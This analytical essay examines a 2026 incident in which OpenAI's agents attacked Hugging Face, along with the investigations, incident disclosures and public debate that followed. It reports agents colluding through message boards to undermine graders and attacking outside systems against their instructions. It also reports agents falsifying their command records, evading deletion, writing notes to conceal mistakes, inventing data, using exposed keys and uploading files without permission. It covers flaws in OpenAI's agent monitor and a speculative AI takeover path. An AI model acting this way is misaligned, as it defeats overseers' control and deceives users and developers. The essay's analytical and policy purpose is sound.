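The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

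OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which ended before the agents attacked its research cluster on 19 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms and say whether a redaction had removed something important. They wrote that none had, except where noted. One redacted passage concerned how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

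### How the findings changed between visits

OpenAI had at first offered two days. An appendix in the PDF version of the report (METR, 2026) shows how much the findings depended on the other four days.

The investigators began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They received more transcripts later, and the full board late on the last day of the first visit. They then asked for a broader set of records, but said they could go ahead without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the records would take too long.

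On the second visit, they tested how complete their records were by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written the messages about Hugging Face were missing from the records. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285, contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

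OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team already had some of them. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them. It estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators did not learn until this third visit that agents had falsified records of their own commands. They found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts.

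The transcripts record what the agents did and wrote, but not what would have made them stop. AISI and Anthropic investigated this for Mythos 5 by replaying its attacks with changes. The METR and Redwood team could not run OpenAI's research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The lack of such experiments is a serious gap, because Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, which had relied on its models' written reasoning, after running them. The findings about why OpenAI's agents attacked also rely on written reasoning. The findings about what the agents did are better supported, since the team could compare the transcripts with the message board.

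### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), far too much for three people to read in six days. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, sort what it found and write summaries. It produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to defer to the model to a substantial extent.

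Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out, since other copies of Sol had joined the attack. According to The Code, a newsletter that archives posts from X, an investigator said that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models it used, but that this kind of work is likely to get harder.

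Three weeks after the report, OpenAI disclosed that 2.15% of the monitored summaries Sol wrote for itself on long tasks during training contained instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. This makes the reliance on Sol look worse. A fault in about one summary in 47 would hardly affect conclusions that rest on hundreds of transcripts, such as the number of agents that joined the attack. It matters more for rare behaviour, such as the few attempts to deceive people that the investigators found, because a model that sometimes hides misbehaviour is a poor tool for showing that such attempts were rare.

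### Whether it set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. They had seen unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, while OpenAI was still investigating. They also corrected the company's first account, which had presented the attack as a search for answers.

In early September, The New York Times published a much more critical article, which The Indian Express also ran as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It reported that OpenAI had dictated the inquiry's terms and confined it to the week of the attack. Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told the newspaper that the investigation had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably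 mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing it.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. The investigators also expressed appreciation and noted that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". That dependence is a reason for caution even though no money changed hands, because a company may refuse future access to a researcher who offends it.

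The investigators are right that few companies have offered as much access to transcripts, but the critics have the stronger argument about scope. When a company chooses the dates and questions, even an honest report can leave out the company's own conduct. In this case, the safeguards and the repairs were among the excluded topics.

### The agents on a German website

Another group, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, found a large incident without OpenAI's help. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which they published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming site that had almost fallen out of use.

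The agents were doing timed tasks that required them to look up facts online. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way around that limit and first posted on the wiki on 24 May. They shared answers and ways to get past OpenAI's restrictions. In June, the site's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. An agent noticed the order and made a backup page with a name starting "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later.

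The wiki's administrator evidently noticed something in June, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the agents' activity went undetected until late August. Von Arx and her colleagues believe that OpenAI also noticed something in June. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited.

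The end of a scheduled run could also explain why the agents stopped. It would not explain why so many addresses visited the site four days later, when the agents were no longer posting, so the group's inference that people at OpenAI were looking at it is reasonable. If it is correct, some staff knew by 26 June that agents had used a public website as a message board. On 27 June, the company's on-call staff found agents using the internal package service in the same way and let the run continue.

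Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before it became public, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged employees from investigating, and said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen before publication. It also said the episode was unconnected to the Hugging Face attack. Von Arx and her colleagues, too, think a different group of agents was responsible.

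METR and Redwood could not have covered the wiki under their agreement. Nearly all of the activity there ended before the period OpenAI had chosen, and the agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The discovery partly answers that question, since it shows a separate group of agents getting around a restriction and cooperating to cheat. But Von Arx's team could see only what the agents had posted. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, which would show much more about their motives.

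### Proposals for independent investigators

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal for thorough investigations that METR made on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead the investigations into the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth.

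Investigators in these inquiries would look for causes in training, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough inquiries, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

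METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In August it got the narrower kind, with transcripts and interviews but neither the research model nor its training data.

Some critics of OpenAI's terms wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, does not need an airline's permission to begin and decides for itself what to publish. Critics have proposed a law requiring AI companies to submit to similar inquiries when an incident passes a set level of severity. Companies usually object that outsiders would see trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The New York Times that nuclear and aircraft manufacturers also have intellectual property to protect, but investigators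 still get access to their systems.

The comparison with air crash investigations is sound on independence, but AI incidents pose two further problems. Crash investigators can usually recover wreckage, but almost all the evidence of an AI incident may be on the developer's computers. Routine repairs can destroy it there, as OpenAI's repairs destroyed the agents' first message board. Crash investigators also understand how an aircraft is supposed to work, whereas nobody can yet read a model's motives from its weights, so investigators of an AI incident need the working model to run experiments on.

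Developers have offered to host embedded evaluators as a voluntary alternative. These outside experts work inside a company with access much like an employee's, and could observe training and talk to staff before anything goes wrong. In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team of six from METR, which is also investigating that company's incidents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examination, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, though he would rather have them than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

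Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

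### OpenAI's 19 published cases

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for publishing cases of misalignment, along with six examples. Its researchers report a case to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company intends to publish cases even before it has finished investigating or found a remedy, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

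OpenAI prioritises disclosing behaviour that arises in a new way, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, each company decides whether its own incidents are worth publishing.

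Most of the first six cases did little or no damage:

- An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 of its own summaries. One told the next instance of the model to ignore the developer's messages, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, mentions another that removed the "obligation to be subservient".
- GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries included the instructions to conceal mistakes. In one, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed to invent plausible figures and to admit it only if the user asked.
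- A model looking for income figures used a login key that somebody had left exposed online. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use.
- Models uploaded files to public websites without permission. One already had the right answer but needed a web page to cite, so it tried to create one.
- Agents in training used OpenAI's package service as a message board, the practice that preceded the July attack.
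- Agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files because of a configuration fault, so one put the workbook on a public site for the others to download.

The spreadsheet case happened in April. Mediafax reports that OpenAI, under its expanded monitoring, now gives that kind of incident its highest grade, P0. The grade reflects the type of behaviour more than the harm done. This is a sensible way to grade warnings, because an agent that publishes a practice spreadsheet may also publish a customer's confidential one.

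By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). OpenAI cautions that its cases do not measure how often such behaviour occurs. A company that publishes only new kinds of incident will leave out repeats of familiar ones, which may be the more serious problem. The rates that OpenAI gives for particular behaviours are more useful for judging frequency. Instructions to conceal mistakes fell from 2.15% of monitored summaries in Sol's training to 0.27% in GPT-6 Astra's. Outsiders cannot tell from those figures whether the later model wrote fewer such instructions or the monitor caught a smaller share of them.

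Publication was slow. OpenAI discovered the use of the exposed key on 25 May, ten days after it happened, and disclosed it 114 days later. One of the file uploads dated from October 2025. If other developers had known in May that agents were leaving each other notes on shared services, they could have checked their own agents. The German wiki incident was not among the first six cases, although it had been public for 12 days.

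### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic argued that the chance of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* explains that this was one level higher than February's "very low". Part of the reason was Mythos 5's behaviour in controlled tests. In one test, several agents competed for resources and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

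On 20 October, METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

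METR's agreement that the risk is "low" is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. If safeguards were keeping the risk low, they might continue to do so as models improved. But the models' limited ability can't be expected to keep it low, because developers are working to make them more capable.

The review also shows the value of letting outsiders see unpublished evidence. Anthropic had left some examples out of the published report, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

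### Pauses, a shelved model and new rules

Developers first stopped tests. OpenAI ended its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests that might have internet access on 23 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's report on the attack, published on 26 August, came with changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described these changes as the least OpenAI could do.

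Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, tested one of these safeguards from 21 July to 11 August. Each had a researcher at OpenAI looking for ways to defeat the system that monitors the company's agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions.

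By mid-September OpenAI had also turned off live internet access during training. After a research model nevertheless gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives these dates, but outsiders cannot check them because they cannot see whether a company's computers are training a model. The episode suggests that OpenAI was quicker to stop than it had been in June.

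During this pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This decision was costly for the company and is the easiest of the changes to check, since anyone can confirm that the model was not released, though the test results behind it are harder to check. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but without comparable results for both models, outsiders cannot tell how much had improved.

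*Managing frontier AI risk* sets out more permanent rules. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The company must review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review covers internal use, which state laws hardly regulate, and would have applied to the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

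OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other dangerous industries write them so that other people can check the reasoning for weak steps. Outsiders need both the argument and the evidence to do this, and METR had some of this material when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

A new central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A visiting evaluator could easily time this, but the system would have made little difference in July, when the slow step was deciding to stop the runs.

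## The dispute over what the incidents warn of

OpenAI's new rules mostly concern containment and monitoring, and hardly anyone denies that the company needed them. After the Hugging Face attack, people argued about whether the incidents were a warning of anything more. They used "warning shot" for at least three different claims, and good evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

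### Three claims in one phrase

The most modest claim is that developers contain and supervise their models badly. Most people in the dispute accept it, including several who think the danger is exaggerated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The other cases also support the claim. Irregular left its customers' tests open to the internet, and AISI did not monitor the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project.

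A second claim is that models under pressure to score well will use means that nobody authorised. OpenAI accepts this, and so does Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Wildeford as saying that the attack "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam". Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Models trained separately by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outsiders' systems. The Decoder points to METR's 44 earlier incidents as a sign that the attack was not a one-off. But the tendency varies greatly between models. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did, so capability alone does not produce the tendency.

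The third claim is that this behaviour, in more capable models, leads towards humans losing control of AI. The evidence for this is much weaker, because no model in these incidents is known to have sought lasting power, and the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a test score. People who hold this claim are extrapolating from a trend, and the dispute is mostly about whether the trend is real and where it leads.

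The claims call for different remedies. Developers can address the first by building better sandboxes and monitoring them. The second also requires changes to training, and perhaps limits on how companies use models internally. Only the third would clearly justify slowing AI development.

### Who called it a warning

OpenAI uses "warning shot" for the first two claims. It means that the incident is evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, communicate through unapproved channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The condition about safeguards implies that proper ones would be enough, a conclusion that suits a company that sells agents. Elsewhere, OpenAI goes a little further. It expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and it mentions "pacing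 capabilities when needed" so that safeguards stay ahead.

Researchers outside the company drew broader conclusions within a day of its announcement. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, described the attack as clear evidence that society does not yet know how to build powerful agents fully safely, because it did real, unintended harm without human direction. Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, called it "a clear warning shot" about misalignment, which people had often dismissed as science fiction.

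Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the attack a "quintessential warning shot" and asked what more evidence anyone could need, short of a significant real-world incident, that AI poses a catastrophic risk. His colleagues concluded that the attack probably fell below the harm thresholds in state reporting laws. The two judgements are compatible, since a warning shot by definition does limited harm. But Bearman does not explain how a break-in is evidence of catastrophic risk.

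Helen Toner (2026) writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it is an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her claim about prevention is true of the models' inclination to cheat, which nobody can reliably train away, but less true of this break-in, which OpenAI could have prevented by giving the agents no route to the internet.

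Toner's main concern is that policy focuses on a model's release, while companies already use their most advanced models internally. Other industries with dangerous internal operations, such as laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, face oversight of those operations. As a first step, Toner proposes that companies regularly run the existing pre-release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every three months. That proposal depends only on the first two claims. Toner adds the third as a reason for urgency, because the companies are trying to build machines that can outmanoeuvre any human and do not know whether they will be able to steer them.

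Experts learned more from the attack about AI models' inclinations than about their abilities. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) says that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Fewer people had expected hundreds of agents to join in without being told to.

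### Ajeya Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI, made the fullest case for the third claim at the end of August, in a personal capacity. Before the investigation, Cotra had expected something much milder. The first announcement had suggested that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers, and Cotra had assumed that reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something ordinary.

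Cotra's argument starts from how quickly the behaviour had changed. Six months earlier, in a typical publicly documented case of reward hacking, a single agent edited a test so it would pass or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ways to undermine the grading, in projects that continued after individual agents had stopped running. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions. Cotra judged that, compared with the earlier cases, this was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

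Cotra then suggests that if agents made another jump of the same size, becoming more cooperative and deceptive and pursuing unwanted goals over longer periods, they might try hard to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Cotra expected frontier models to be able to set up such a "rogue deployment" within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Cotra thinks a takeover would take longer, though some readers took this as a forecast of one within six months. In this scenario, the hidden agents would recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents would come to control how it developed later systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems too, so the agents could seize power by force.

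Cotra fears that later warnings will be harder to see. The July agents tried to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have focused on fooling human investigators if the investigators had seemed to be the obstacle. Later agents may be better at hiding evidence of what they did, and companies may play down what they find.

The investigators' report gives some support to this fear. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their records showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts but seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning. The investigators do not know why, but one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so its models may not have learned to consider who reads it. If so, researchers could see what happened in July partly because the agents did not disguise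 their reasoning. A rogue deployment inside a company would also have no outside victim, and the outside victim was the first to notice the intrusion in July.

The argument has several problems. "More than halfway" can't be measured, because nobody has observed the other end. The argument also compares published cases, and companies had published little about what their agents did internally. Part of the jump came from how OpenAI ran the agents, with tens of thousands at once on one shared service and many of them given impossible tasks. Models with the same tendencies would have done much less if OpenAI had run them one at a time.

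The path to takeover also has many steps, and each must succeed. If there are six, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a plausible story can be unlikely to come true. Even so, a 12% chance of takeover may be worth acting on.

The attack is weak evidence for the last part of Cotra's path, because it would have been nearly as likely even if models would cheat on tests but never go on to seek power. It is much better evidence for the first part, because it shows that agents can defeat a working control and organise themselves without permission.

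There is also evidence that the agents held back. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a mode that only simulates the result. Wijk and colleagues describe another agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, for ethical reasons, but kept using stolen credentials. This restraint is some evidence that the agents did not want to cause harm, but it offers little reassurance about control, because it was the agents' own choice.

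Some people at the AI companies want governments to prepare for the possibility that Cotra describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development. Signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They may not all accept the third claim, since someone can want the means to slow development without being sure of needing them. The blog itself argues that governments will be too late if they begin only when they need a slowdown, because coordinating one would take a long time. It adds that waiting a year always looks attractive because better AI will be available by then.

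### Did the models just do their task?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected on 22 July to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Khlaaf argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, in a system working on a task "it was directed and given access to do". Khlaaf added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes, or the tools that testers give to models.

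OpenAI's instructions contradict part of this. OpenAI limited the agents to one specified weakness and warned them that any other approach would count as a failure. It also had not given them access to Hugging Face's servers. Khlaaf could not have known the exact instructions, because the investigators did not describe them until 26 August.

Khlaaf is right that the agents had not acquired a purpose unrelated to the test. But a system that pursues a faulty reward by attacking strangers is an example of the second claim, so the objection is mostly about terminology. Developers have known about reward hacking for a decade and still cannot prevent it reliably. Common Dreams argues that the attack is alarming because the models were essentially doing their assignment. An ordinary goal can be enough to lead such a model to cause harm.

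Khlaaf's account also does not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others.

### Was the failure human?

Security specialists have tended to see an ordinary failure of isolation. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes several of them. Martin Boone thought an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Daniel Card said OpenAI had not put enough effort into the environment and its controls. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security research firm, called the incident a huge control failure. Williams told Kahn and Forlini that OpenAI's claim that the system was "highly isolated" was either a cop-out or marketing.

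*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, by the security engineer Horatau (2026), contains the most detailed version of this case. Engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and web browser designers now assume that an attacker will eventually escape one, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI instead relied on a sandbox in which every agent could reach the same connected service. A different internal model later found key material that earlier activity had left where any agent could read it, and used that material to take control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

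IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes how OpenAI reacted, which fits the company's handling of the alert in June. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET said "the front door was left open" for some of the accounts that the agents entered on other services.

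That image fits the credentials posted publicly but not the attack on Hugging Face as a whole, because those credentials only opened users' accounts. The agents reached the company's own servers through previously unknown software flaws.

Horatau also writes that almost everything OpenAI presents as an ability of the model is a joint property of the model and its environment. This is the best short account of the incident, but it counts against the conclusion that AI had little to do with it, because a less capable or less persistent model in the same environment would not have got out. Fixing one mistake did not contain the agents, which soon got out through the rebuilt service.

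The human-failure reading is right about the first claim but does not refute the second, and it even gives slight cause for worry about the third. People will keep making mistakes when they configure tests, so if only perfect containment keeps a model out of other people's systems, it will eventually get into them.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues instead in Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. He thinks regulation would have to be global to work, which looks impossible at present, and that AI companies' money would weaken national rules in the United States. He accepts that the danger is real but has little hope for the remedies that Toner and Bearman want. Better defences would help Hugging Face no matter who attacked it, but they would do less against agents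 that a developer has given access to its own network.

### Three claims about what happened

In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article that treated the attack as chiefly a human failure. Townhall, a conservative news site, summarised the article and concluded that the problem was "human judgment, not artificial intelligence spontaneously developing malicious intent". Townhall's summary supports that conclusion with three factual claims, each of which is partly right. Any mistakes may be Townhall's rather than the Bulletin's.

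Townhall says that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards. This is true of the filters that block hacking requests. Both models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that accompany OpenAI's public products. It was not Wijk and colleagues' task to judge whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its safety training, and the agents defeated the sandbox themselves.

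Townhall also says that OpenAI removed the restrictions partly so that the models would not give up on hard work. That was not OpenAI's stated reason, and the research model's persistence came from its training.

According to Townhall, the 1,200 "jailbreaks" were really one model run 1,200 times. The main set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied actually came from two models, with 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. The 1,200 figure also includes every agent that used the message board, many of which did not join the attack.

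This correction makes a good point, because a thousand copies of a model share the same training and so don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence about how AI behaves. But each agent had its own task, computing budget and record of what it had done, and the agents divided up work and argued with one another. Being copies may have made that easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggest that this was because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Companies also deploy many copies of one model as agents, so a fault in the model appears in all of them.

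Townhall's most serious claim is that engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. Something like this happened on 27 June, when on-call staff knew agents were misusing the package service and let the run continue. But that was an earlier run, which ended in the outage of 4 July. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI watched the attack on Hugging Face as it happened a week later. OpenAI connected its models with the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about something else.

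OpenAI should be criticised for the July attack because nobody was watching the agents. thezvi calls this "a total lack of oversight" and quotes a report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The lack of monitoring does not excuse the company, but it undermines the idea that the agents went as far as they did because people wanted to see what would happen.

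### Was it publicity?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in *'Primarily a PR story'*, an article in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, that OpenAI was promoting the incident as part of a campaign that began in 2019, when the company at first withheld its model GPT-2 because of the danger of misuse. He said the explicit message of such announcements is that the technology is dangerous, and the implicit one is that it is powerful and deserves investment and favourable regulation. The newspaper adds that few people cared when Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI's announcement five days later made it famous.

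Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, made a similar point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that anyone who had committed criminal hacking would have had lawyers write the press release, not their marketing team.

Platformer calls the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, which attacked one of its partners, and the company didn't notice for days while the matter went to law enforcement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew whose models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have invented it. A marketing department also would not want the findings that OpenAI published in August.

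A weaker version of the objection still holds. The first announcement used flattering terms such as "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and suggested that a still more capable model was on its way to customers. Readers were right to be suspicious of this wording, which may have been chosen for publicity, but a wish for publicity cannot explain the break-in.

Thickstun also argued that computer systems need not become less secure if attackers and defenders have comparable technology, because models that find weaknesses help both. Systems may even become more secure, since AI is cheaper than expert analysts. During the attack, the two sides did not have comparable technology, because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. This was partly avoidable, since, as thezvi points out, Hugging Face had not applied beforehand to the programmes through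 which OpenAI and Anthropic give trusted defenders more access. Thickstun's argument is about how well AI can hack, and has little bearing on whether agents will stay within their instructions.

### Do words like "civilisation" mislead?

At the end of August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account of the incident, in which he described three "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI, each arising from the remains of the last. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints and agrees with a long objection by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth.

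Seth complains that Patel described agents as giddy with excitement, desperate and willing to die for one another. In Seth's view, agents are software and do not feel or want anything. Seth thinks such language distracts people from the lax sandboxing that let the attack happen, makes them misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, describes the civilisations more plainly as thousands of agents leaving text files in a shared folder that OpenAI had given them permission to write to.

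Kubin accurately describes how the message board started but leaves out what the agents used it for, including planning an attack and dividing up the work.

Some of the emotional language came from the agents. They wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the board, and one was asked to accept "permadeath" in an experiment likely to ruin its chances. Models learn to write from human text, so these phrases are poor evidence of feelings, and Seth is right to object when a writer presents them as evidence of feelings.

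Seth goes too far in the other direction by comparing agents to water running downhill and writing that they do "what their code tells them to do". No programmer wrote instructions for attacking Hugging Face. The behaviour emerged from OpenAI's training of the models in ways the company did not expect and has not fully explained.

Such a description is reasonable if it helps people predict what an agent will do. "The agents were trying to fool the grader" meets that test because it explains why they looked for the grader's code when they already had the answers, and people can use it without settling whether agents are conscious. "The agents were giddy" doesn't help predict anything. "Civilisation" suggests that something survived each time OpenAI wiped the board, and there may be a little truth in that. The research model was in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned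 the habit there. But the agent that started the main July board did not know of any earlier one, and Patel's image of ashes makes the connection sound much better established than it is.

The third claim doesn't depend on this vocabulary, because a group of programs with no feelings could still take over a company's computers.

### Why this incident drew attention

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August, begins by observing that little about the attack was new. It lists earlier signals, beginning with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Congress's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July the security firm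 Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish, but hardly anyone outside the security press noticed.

The essay offers two explanations for the different response in July. One is that a model escaping from its makers makes a good story, and specialists usually show officials graphs of capabilities instead. The other is that the companies themselves said the incident mattered, whereas Anthropic had reported Mythos Preview's escape in a 244-page system card and the details of the Mexican attacks had come from little-known security firms. The essay concludes that people have to engineer warning shots by making sure that important incidents reach decision-makers in a form they can understand.

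The muted reaction to Hugging Face's own disclosure seems to support this. But OpenAI's announcement also added a major fact, that there was no human attacker, so comparing the two reactions can't show how much depended on who was speaking and how much on what they said.

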